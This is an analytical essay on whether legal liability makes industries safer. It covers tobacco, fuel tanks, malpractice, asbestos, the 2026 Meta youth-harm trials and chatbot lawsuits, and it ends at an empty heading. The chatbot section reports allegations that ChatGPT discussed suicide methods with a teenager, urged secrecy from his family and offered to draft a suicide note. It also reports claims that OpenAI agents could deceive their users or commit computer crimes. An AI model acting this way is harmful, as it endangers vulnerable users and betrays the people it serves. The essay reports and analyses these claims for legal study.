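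Profits can hold up for some time as smoking declines if prices rise. Eisenhauer and colleagues found that Canadian manufacturers raised their pre-tax prices by an average of C$23.20 per carton of 200 cigarettes between 2014 and the first half of 2021. In most provinces, that was more than the increase in tobacco taxes. The companies were under creditor protection for the last two years of that period.

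A payment based on profit also doesn't directly make each additional sale more expensive, as the American charge on each pack does, so in theory it gives the companies less reason to raise prices and does less to reduce smoking. But neither payment rewards a company for making a safer product. If the claimants take half of a company's profit, a C$30 million redesign costs its owners only C$15 million, but the redesign doesn't reduce what the company owes for the harm that cigarettes have already done.

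In 2022, Eisenhauer and colleagues called the negotiations a historic opportunity to restructure the industry and pay for measures to reduce smoking. The final plan set aside C$1 billion for a foundation to study tobacco-related disease, released the companies and their affiliates from claims over past conduct, and let them keep selling cigarettes.

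## Whether liability made other industries safer

Cigarettes may be an unusual case, because nobody knew how to make burning tobacco safe and the illness took decades to appear. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021) examined the main reviews of research on whether liability deters harm in other industries, and found the evidence inconclusive in every field except the liability of company directors to their shareholders. Most of the studies test whether people become less careful when a state reduces the damages victims can collect. Fewer examine what happens when a company's costs start to depend on how safe it is.

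### Fuel tanks and risk-priced insurance

Until about 1990, most filling stations in America stored fuel in underground tanks of bare steel, which rust and can leak into drinking water. From 1988, federal rules required owners to show that they could pay for a cleanup. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds to help them, financed mostly by fuel taxes. Each fund charged every owner the same small fee, whether the tanks were new or badly corroded.

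By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to keep its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners had to buy private insurance. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents*. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 a year by replacing them.

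*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states before and after the change. Michigan's annual rate fell from 6.51 to 2.56 leaks per 100 sites, while Illinois's fell from 5.23 to 2.82. Michigan's extra improvement amounted to more than 3,000 avoided leaks over eight years, which would have cost about $400 million to clean up. About half of its advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open and leaked less. The other half came from closing leak-prone stations, although the two states closed a similar share of their stations overall.

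The study's main weakness is that only one state, Michigan, changed its policy. Michigan also already had older tanks and more leaks, so it had more to gain from federal rules that forced owners everywhere to upgrade by 1998. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but they risked fines of $11,000 a day, and buyers usually tested a site before purchase. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

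Ordinary lawsuits would probably have done less, because many gas stations were small businesses and a bad leak could cost more to clean up than the station was worth. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011) that small firms could escape fines by going bankrupt, and that firms ignored rules requiring them to manage the risk.

A second example is a 2001 Texas law that made oil and gas drillers buy insurance for damage they could not afford to pay for themselves. Premiums depended partly on a driller's safety record, according to the American Economic Association. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms then did substantially less environmental damage and produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

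### Hospitals and doctors

Most American doctors have malpractice insurance, but their premiums rarely depend on their own claims history. Only about 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence make a claim, and one in six valid claims receives nothing. Lawsuits still take up doctors' time, cause them stress and damage their reputations, and insurance does not cover these harms. Many states have capped damages for pain and suffering, so researchers can test whether care gets worse when doctors and hospitals have less to fear from lawsuits.

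Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that liability made hospitals safer. An earlier version of their study, which Nora Freeman Engstrom describes in the online law journal Jotwell, compared five states that capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with 26 states that did not. After the caps, a broad range of preventable injuries in hospitals gradually rose by 10 to 15 per cent. Most of the extra mistakes were not fatal. The study relied on billing records, which miss many injuries, and Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in health care might explain the result.

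*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2015) found that caps on malpractice damages had little effect on the quality of care. The study used hospital records from 1977 to 2005 to compare states that adopted caps with states that did not. It measured deaths in hospital from selected conditions, avoidable admissions, injuries to mothers and preventable complications in childbirth. None of these clearly got worse, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals rule out an increase of more than about 7 per cent in any of them.

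These findings are less contradictory than they look. Zabinski and Black counted a wider range of mistakes, and the caps they studied came into force just as Frakes and Jena's hospital data ended, so a gradual decline in safety after those caps would hardly appear in that data. Frakes and Jena's results are good evidence that caps did not cause a large increase in deaths, but weaker evidence that hospitals stayed as careful as before.

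Frakes and Jena also studied a different kind of reform, in which about 16 states stopped judging doctors by what other doctors in the same area did and switched to a national standard during the study period. Under the old rule, a doctor in a place with poor care could meet the legal standard by giving poor care. After the switch, avoidable admissions fell by 35 to 55 per cent where care had been relatively poor, or by 26 to 35 per cent under a different weighting of the data. Where care had been better than average, it did not clearly decline. These effects are very large for a change in a legal rule, and they come from a small number of states. In the published version, Frakes and Jena say only that quality "may improve".

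If the finding is right, it supports Craswell's point that behaviour depends less on the size of the penalty than on how the penalty changes with conduct. A cap lowers the cost of being found negligent but doesn't change what counts as negligence. When the standard rises, a doctor who used to be safe from lawsuits has to improve to stay safe.

Limits on joint liability may have worked similarly. Under the traditional rule, a patient injured by several defendants could collect the whole award from any of them, so a careless doctor might leave the hospital to pay. Many states have restricted this rule. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) lists six results in which care around childbirth improved after such restrictions, three in which nothing changed and none in which it got worse. A plausible explanation is that each defendant became responsible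 for more of the harm it had caused, even though patients could sometimes collect less in total.

In their review of more than 100 findings, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that patients mostly did no worse under caps on damages. They note exceptions, including a 2012 study in which deaths from medical and surgical complications rose, and warn that a study may find no effect because its data are too imprecise to detect one. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, and hospitals benefit from caps.

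The review cites more direct evidence against deterrence from American military hospitals, where active-duty patients cannot sue for malpractice. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that this immunity made births less safe, though it reduced diagnostic tests and hospital spending. Doctors evidently have other reasons to be careful, including professional training and concern for their patients.

Liability might even increase deaths by making safety more expensive. Rubin and Shepherd examined accidental deaths not involving motor vehicles in American states from 1981 to 2000. They associate limits on lawsuits with about 24,000 fewer deaths, and suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical services cheaper. But deaths rose in states whose limits let courts reduce awards when a victim's own insurance had already paid.

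### Suppliers of medical implants

In the 1980s Vitek, a small Texas company, sold jaw implants that contained Teflon made by DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent millions of dollars on its defence. At about the same time, lawsuits over silicone breast implants alarmed other suppliers, and several large companies stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

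Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patenting of plastics by the companies that supplied implant makers did not change significantly, probably because implants were a tiny part of their market. In 1998 Congress protected these suppliers from most lawsuits over implants.

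The study measured patents rather than injuries, so it is not evidence of whether patients were better or worse off. But it does show how liability can affect a company that has no useful precaution to take. DuPont had not designed the implants and could not make them safer, so it could reduce its legal costs only by no longer supplying the material. This lost it very little revenue, whereas a cigarette maker would have had to give up its main business.

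### Asbestos

Asbestos companies could have protected people much earlier than they did. By 1935 they already knew that the dust damaged workers' lungs. That year the president of Raybestos-Manhattan wrote to a lawyer at Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". The companies could have warned the people who handled their products, and employers could have controlled the dust or used other materials.

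Few victims sued for another generation. The diseases often took decades to develop, and workers' compensation laws prevented most employees from suing their own employers. The law changed in 1973, when a federal appeals court ruled in *Borel v. Fibreboard* that manufacturers were strictly liable to an insulation worker they had failed to warn. Tens of thousands of claims followed. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and more than 70 other companies had done the same by the mid-2000s. Since 1995 the trust that took over Johns-Manville's liabilities has paid most victims at most a tenth of the value of their claims.

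American use of asbestos peaked in 1973 at about 800,000 tonnes and fell by more than half by 1980. There is no comparison group to show how much of that fall lawsuits caused, and in the same years workplace limits on asbestos dust became stricter and the public learned of the danger. The lawsuits probably helped reduce the use of asbestos in new products, but they could not protect people who had already breathed in the dust.

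Even bankruptcy is a weak deterrent if it is far enough in the future. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar of damages due in thirty years costs less than six cents today. The managers weighing that cost will usually have retired before the claims arrive.

### Reputation and car recalls

A company that is sued can lose customers and investors as well as the money it pays in damages. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The damage to the companies' reputations, measured as the fall in share value beyond what the penalties and corrected accounts explained, was more than seven times as large.

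Polluters seem to suffer much less reputational damage than companies that mislead investors. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties alone would justify. Misled investors can refuse to lend to a company or buy its shares, but people who live near a factory often buy nothing from it. Similarly, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI risks, expects insurers to prevent more harm in accidents that hurt outsiders than in those that hurt customers, because customers already put some pressure on companies to make safe products.

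Customers can't apply that pressure if they don't know about a danger, and lawsuits sometimes reveal one. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after the ignition switch in her Chevrolet Cobalt slipped out of position and cut the engine. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer discovered that General Motors had later improved the switch without changing its part number, which made the change hard to trace. In February 2014, GM began a recall that eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. The federal safety regulator had twice decided not to open an investigation. GM's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

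Fear of lawsuits can also encourage this kind of concealment. Givelber cites a car industry engineer's claim that liability discourages both frank criticism of existing designs and improvements to them, but adds that direct evidence of such effects is hard to find. A legal treatise he quotes points out that a manufacturer gains most by fixing a fault early, when few past buyers could use the change as evidence and it could protect many future buyers. GM's improved switch protected later buyers, but older cars stayed on the road with the dangerous one.

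### When the bill follows the risk

| Case | Could the payer cut its costs by being safer? | Was a precaution known? | How soon would it save money? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan fuel tanks | Yes, through lower premiums | Yes | Within a year | Fewer leaks |
| Doctors, after caps on damages | Slightly, since premiums rarely depend on their record | Often | Uncertain | Mixed |
| Suppliers of implant materials | Only by leaving the market | No | At once, by leaving | Fewer new implants |
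| Asbestos makers | Yes, through fewer future claims | Yes | After decades | Widespread disease, then bankruptcy |

Liability for fuel tank leaks met all three conditions that seem to matter: the charge varied with the risk, owners knew how to prevent leaks, and they saw an early reward for doing so. Steel can take decades to rust through, but insurers charged owners each year for leaks that had not happened yet. Asbestos makers faced no such charge when it could have prevented the most harm. Cigarette makers paid the states every year, but they owed the same amount for a safer cigarette.

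Not every result fits this pattern. Doctors appear to have responded to a higher legal standard even though their premiums hardly depended on their own conduct. General Motors took about a decade to recall cars with a faulty switch, even though a better one would have cost less than a dollar per car and the crashes followed soon after the sale. Police and families often blamed the driver, so few people knew they had a claim against the company. Even when a precaution is cheap and injuries happen soon after the sale, liability does little to encourage safety if nobody connects the injuries to the product.

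Companies may also resist a system that makes them pay for risk. In December 2014 Michigan brought back a state cleanup fund, paid for by a fee on fuel sales. The Arab American News credits the state's petroleum trade association with the law's passage and says the fund would save owners thousands of dollars a year by replacing costly insurance. The owners also had a reasonable argument. Michigan still had about 8,500 leaking sites with unfinished cleanups, according to Corp! Magazine's *Michigan Underground Storage Tank Cleanup Fund Signed Into Law*. Its author, who sat on a state advisory board, blamed this partly on the lack of a fund. Private insurance gave owners a reason to prevent new leaks but did not guarantee that anyone would pay to clean up the old ones.

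## The social media addiction trials

On 24 and 25 March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found against Meta over harm to children who used its platforms. The California jury also found against Google's YouTube. Lawyers in both cases used methods that had worked against cigarette makers after 1995. They blamed the product's design and used the company's own documents and staff to prove what it knew.

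In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Meta research leaked by a whistleblower, Frances Haugen. The research showed that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *41 states sue Meta, claiming Instagram, Facebook are addictive, harm kids*. The 41 states sued two years after the leak. Smokers' lawyers needed about forty years to get comparable documents from the cigarette companies.

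### Suing over design instead of content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user but generally not the platform. Courts usually dismiss a suit against the platform early, before the plaintiff's lawyers see any internal documents. Like the federal warning label on cigarettes, Section 230 gave companies a way to block claims under state law.

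But Section 230 does not cover what a platform does itself. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo. A federal appeals court let the case continue because the parents were suing over a feature Snap had built, not anything a user had posted.

New Mexico planned its case around this distinction. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the state sued Meta over its own design choices and statements and deliberately avoided suing it as a publisher. The California case concerned features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

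Meta has a reasonable objection to this approach. An endless feed of dull posts would not keep a child awake, so the harm depends partly on the content, and deciding how to present content is much of what a publisher does. After a later verdict in New Mexico, Meta also claimed a constitutional right to manage its platforms as it thinks best (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). The New Mexico trial judge rejected the Section 230 defence, but if appeal courts accept it, the 2026 verdicts will be much less useful to other plaintiffs.

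### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified only as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said the platforms had addicted her and worsened her mental health. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial, according to Engadget's *Jury rules against Meta and YouTube in social media addiction case*. Her case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth.

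Over six weeks in Los Angeles, the jurors heard from the plaintiff, expert witnesses and company executives, including Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. They then deliberated for more than 40 hours across nine days, Fortune (2026) reports. They found that both companies had been negligent in designing or running their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. According to Newsday, they also found that each company knew its platform could be dangerous to minors and did not adequately warn of the danger. Ten of the twelve jurors supported every finding, one more than California requires in a civil case.

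The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta responsible for 70 per cent and YouTube for 30 per cent, so Meta owed $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. One juror said they had wanted the companies "to feel it", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

Meta responded that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Cigarette makers made a similar argument when they blamed a smoker's job or family history, but Meta's version is stronger because lung cancer is rare among non-smokers, whereas teenagers become depressed for many reasons. K.G.M. had an advantage over smokers, since a jury can hardly say that a six-year-old knowingly accepted the risk. Google argued that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

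The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta and Google both appealed in July.

Meta has settled other cases before they reached a jury. In May it settled with a school district that blamed social media for disrupting learning and raising its costs, which averted the first trial of a school's claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). In late October it settled with an 18-year-old from Mississippi during jury selection in Los Angeles. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) says her claim against Snap continued, along with a 16-year-old girl's. Cigarette makers refused to settle for forty years because they thought any payment would attract more claims. Meta already faces thousands of claims, so it has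 less to gain from refusing.

### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that the company had called its platforms safe despite repeated warnings from employees, and that its algorithms had steered children's accounts towards sexual material and predatory adults. The state also alleged that Meta lacked effective age checks and had designed its products to be addictive.

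After a trial of nearly seven weeks, the jury found that Meta had made misleading statements and had unfairly taken advantage of children's inexperience. State law allows a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. Quartz reports that the jury found 75,000 violations, 37,500 under each of two provisions, which produced the $375 million total. One juror said the number of violations was an estimate of how many New Mexico teenagers Meta might have affected. The state had wanted the jury to use Meta's own count of 208,000 teenage users a month, which would have brought the penalty to about $2.1 billion.

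A penalty calculated this way depends on how many people the company misled or exploited, not on how badly they were hurt. Meta could reduce its exposure to the claims about misleading statements by making its platforms safer, but it would be cheaper to stop calling them safe. That would help less against the claim that it exploited children.

Penalties charged per violation can also be enormous. In September a second New Mexico jury found more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection law in the Cambridge Analytica privacy case. At $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was about $215 billion. The judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, or roughly $12,000 for each resident of the state. Law360's *Takeaways From Meta's $25B Data Privacy Trial Loss* describes this as probably the largest commercial verdict in American history, before adjusting for inflation.

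The second phase of the child-safety case concerned public nuisance, a claim that someone's conduct harms the whole community. A court that accepts such a claim can order the defendant to stop the harm or clean it up. Judge Bryan Biedscheid, who heard this phase without a jury, compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to the pollution factories produce. On 6 August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. He also ordered five years of changes, including a 90-hour monthly limit and no overnight notifications for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots, and prominent warnings. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the changes apply only in New Mexico and that the judge set no deadline for introducing them. Meta said it would appeal.

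### Meta's settlement with the other states

Twelve days later, a trial of the other states' claims began in federal court in Oakland, California, with four states going first. *Meta faces a $1.4 trillion reckoning in latest trial* (Bell, 2026) put the most Meta could owe at $1.4 trillion. On 26 August Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement that day.

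Meta will pay the states between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion, according to the Minnesota Attorney General (2026). Meta (2026) puts the range at $12.7 billion to about $18 billion. Meta's figures are probably higher because they include Texas, which is on Meta's list of participating states but not on California's. Meta will pay in yearly instalments over ten years.

The agreement also requires changes to Instagram and Facebook for users under 18. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day, a default block from midnight to 6am, no notifications during the school day and no display of like counts. Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies and report to the states.

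The deal works differently from the tobacco settlements of the 1990s, to which state officials compared it. Cigarette makers owe a charge on every pack, which they passed on to smokers. Meta's guaranteed payment is a fixed sum for past conduct, so its shareholders will probably bear most of it. Meta also has to change its product, and the court can enforce the changes, whereas the tobacco agreement restricted advertising but did not change the cigarette. Because neither payment falls if the product becomes safer, any improvement in safety will come from the rules in the settlement and not from the $12.7 billion.

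Meta will owe the remaining $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and each make a matching payment. Meta's limits would then tighten to one hour a day, with a block from 10pm to 7am. Meta says that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another. If that is right, the company might gladly pay $5.3 billion to have its rivals follow the same rules. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the rivals would meet the conditions, since they were not part of the case, according to the Daily Journal. The parties replied that states were already suing those companies or considering laws that would impose similar limits.

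Critics object to what the settlement leaves out. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Jennifer King, a Stanford researcher, who notes that the settlement does not address infinite scroll. Autoplay stays on unless a teenager or parent turns it off. Infinite scroll and autoplay were two of the main features at issue in the K.G.M. case. Gonzalez Rogers worried about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise them.

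New Mexico, which did not join the settlement, considers it weaker than the state's own court order, according to Fortune (2026). The comparison is less clear on time limits. The national limit of two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, is stricter than New Mexico's 90 hours a month, but parents can remove the national limit.

### The sums and the cases still pending

MacRumors' *Meta Agrees to Limit Teens' Time on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) gives Meta's 2025 net income as $60.5 billion, lower than the $74 billion Yusuf used.

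| What Meta owes | Amount | Share of 2025 net income |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. verdict | $4.2 million | 0.007% |
| New Mexico jury's penalty | $375 million | 0.6% |
| New Mexico penalty plus the judge's order | $942 million | 1.6% |
| Guaranteed part of the states' settlement | $12.7 billion | 21% |
| New Mexico privacy ruling | $25 billion | 41% |

Meta earns $4.2 million, its share of the verdict, in about 37 minutes. YouTube's share is an even smaller part of its parent company's profit. The states' settlement is far larger, but spread over ten years it averages about 2 per cent of Meta's 2025 profit a year. Meta's shares rose 5 per cent in early after-hours trading following the $375 million verdict, which The Durango Herald took as a sign that investors were shrugging it off. The rise added about $75 billion to the company's value, so investors were probably reacting to other news as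 well.

The K.G.M. verdict matters mainly as a guide to what other claims are worth. Individuals and school districts have thousands of similar lawsuits pending, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), and the states' settlement does not release them. A thousand awards of $4.2 million against Meta would total $4.2 billion, or 7 per cent of a year's profit, and about 14,000 would equal all of it.

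Most of these claims will probably settle for much less, if they succeed at all. In the federal Engle cases, cigarette makers settled for about a twentieth as much per case as Philip Morris paid per lost trial. At that ratio, a thousand claims would cost Meta about $210 million, which it earns in little more than a day. More test verdicts would help show which estimate is closer.

The pending claims concern harm that has already happened, so Meta cannot reduce them by changing Instagram now. But new children join every year, and a safer product would prevent some of their claims. Meta would also see the savings sooner than asbestos or cigarette makers would have. K.G.M. won about eleven years after she started using Instagram. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar due in eleven years costs 35 cents today, while a dollar due in thirty years costs less than six cents.

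### What changed in the products, and why

| Date | Change | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Meta launches Teen Accounts, with automatic protections for teenagers and more control for parents | Lawsuits and proposed laws |
| October 2025 | Instagram announces content limits for under-18s, modelled on film ratings | Publicity |
| August 2026, with no deadline | A judge orders time limits and warnings in New Mexico | Lawsuit |
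| August 2026, with six months for the product changes | Meta agrees to daily limits, a night block and hidden likes in the participating states | Lawsuit |

Meta presents Teen Accounts as the result of years of work with parents and experts. Bad publicity had begun by 2021, so it does not easily explain why Meta launched them in 2024. The states had sued Meta by then. As of August 2026, they had been negotiating with the company for more than two years, with technical experts on both sides, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). The US Senate also passed a children's online safety bill in July 2024. It is impossible to tell from the timing whether the lawsuits or the prospect of new laws mattered more.

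Publicity is a more plausible reason for the content limits, because Section 230 already protected Meta from most suits over what users post. The comparison with films was also easy for parents to understand. After the Motion Picture Association objected to Meta's use of its PG-13 label, Meta agreed in March 2026 to use it less (Reuters, *Meta to limit PG-13 rating use for teen accounts*, 2026). The agreement did not cover the limits themselves.

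The lawsuits clearly brought about the August 2026 changes, though other pressures may have contributed. James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, credits both the evidence emerging at the trial and a bill pending in California. Meta describes the settlement as building on its earlier efforts, and it did have Teen Accounts before the trial, but it agreed to the two-hour limit only after the trial had begun. Meta says teenagers move to other apps, which gives it a commercial reason not to have acted alone, since it would have lost users to rivals without limits.

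## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

Chatbot makers have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than Meta does, because chatbots write their own replies, while Meta's platforms mostly show what other people have posted. By December 2026, users, bereaved families and nine states had filed at least 45 suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. No jury appears to have decided one yet, so the evidence consists of allegations, early rulings, one important settlement in a case against another company, and the changes companies made while the suits were pending.

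### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to chatbots that play fictional characters on the app Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, where both founders had worked. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025).

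The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead. She said they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of software that generates a chatbot's replies.) She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the chats.

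The ruling left the company some room to argue later that chatbot output is speech. Conway said only that she was "not prepared" to call it speech at that stage, and she accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote, according to AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. She also let Garcia continue suing Google. The parties settled in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and other judges are free to disagree with it.

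### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations when they searched his devices. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. The law firm Hooper Lundy, in *First Lawsuits Related to Impact of Chatbots on Mental Health* (2025), called the case the first wrongful death suit against the company.

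Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for Adam's parents, alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from letting his family find out, and offered to draft a suicide note. It counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. It also alleges that OpenAI's detection software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, but that OpenAI never ended a conversation.

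The parents accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, and bring each claim under both strict liability and negligence. The strict liability claims don't require them to prove that OpenAI was careless. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents call ChatGPT defective on the grounds that it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

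The lawyers focus on two decisions from May 2024. They allege that OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's flat refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction never to "change or quit the conversation". Days later, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The lawyers say it had compressed months of safety testing into a week to announce the model a day before a Google event. They also point out that ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted books, so OpenAI knew how to make it refuse. This is good evidence that a precaution was available and easy to add. Refusing may not have been safer, though, because a suicidal person who meets a refusal may not turn to anyone else.

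OpenAI replies that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The two sides may mostly disagree about which tests count. The parents' lawyers cite the safety report for GPT-5, a later model, which OpenAI published in August 2025. They infer from it that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o on single questions, where it handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time. In tests with longer conversations, its success rate fell to 73.5 per cent. GPT-4o could therefore have passed its tests and still been unsafe for someone who talked to it for hours a day.

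### Blaming the user

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that Adam had told the chatbot about having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI added that he described repeatedly reaching out to people he trusted in the weeks before he died.

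OpenAI also argued that the harm resulted "in whole or in part" from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, according to PC Gamer. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* reports that the company's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited questions about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's article of the same title as Bloomberg Law's (2025).

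Cigarette makers also blamed the customer. They argued that smokers had knowingly accepted a danger, but they could not plausibly argue misuse, because smokers used cigarettes as intended. OpenAI argues that Adam broke its rules. This defence is weak if the maker could foresee the misuse, and OpenAI clearly foresaw conversations about suicide, because it wrote instructions for handling them and ran software to detect them. It would be even harder for OpenAI to argue that Adam knowingly accepted the danger, because few families in early 2025 knew of any such danger from a chatbot, and Adam was 16.

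Either side could cite the 100 suggestions that Adam seek help. They show that a safeguard worked many times, but they also suggest that ChatGPT had repeatedly detected that he was suicidal, which makes it harder for OpenAI to explain why the conversations continued.

Blaming the user may reduce an award without defeating the claim. Particle.news lists comparative fault, under which a jury divides the blame, among OpenAI's defences. In California, injured people can recover part of their loss even if they were mostly at fault. If a jury put 80 per cent of the blame on the user, as the *Cipollone* jury did on the smoker, OpenAI would still owe $600,000 of a $3 million loss. The family faces a greater risk from the argument that something else caused the death, because OpenAI would owe nothing if the jury accepted it.

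### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither. It also alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and got children addicted, and that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use it. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) describes a consumer protection suit with ten counts. The state also claims that ChatGPT is a public nuisance, as New Mexico claimed Meta's platforms were.

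Florida wants Altman to pay personally, alleging that he chose which features to release and disregarded the risk to life. If he lost, he would bear the cost of the judgment instead of shareholders and customers, unless OpenAI or an insurer reimbursed him.

On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. It would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026) reports that Uthmeier contends the company has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology. He had earlier widened an investigation of OpenAI to consider criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI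 development with new filing*).

OpenAI could treat damages as a running cost, but such an order would force it to change what it does or stop. A judge in Highlands County would in effect be setting rules in advance for a company with users all over the world. That makes the request powerful, but it also gives a court good reason to hesitate, since the judge would have to decide before any trial which guardrails were adequate.

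Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, though nine state courts will now consider similar claims. The main allegation is again that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. OpenAI could reduce its future exposure to that allegation by making ChatGPT safer or by claiming less about its safety.

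These suits also allege that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, could commit computer crimes or deceive the people they work for. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests such agents. That count is the closest any of these suits comes to the accidents that researchers fear from more capable systems.

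### The other suits

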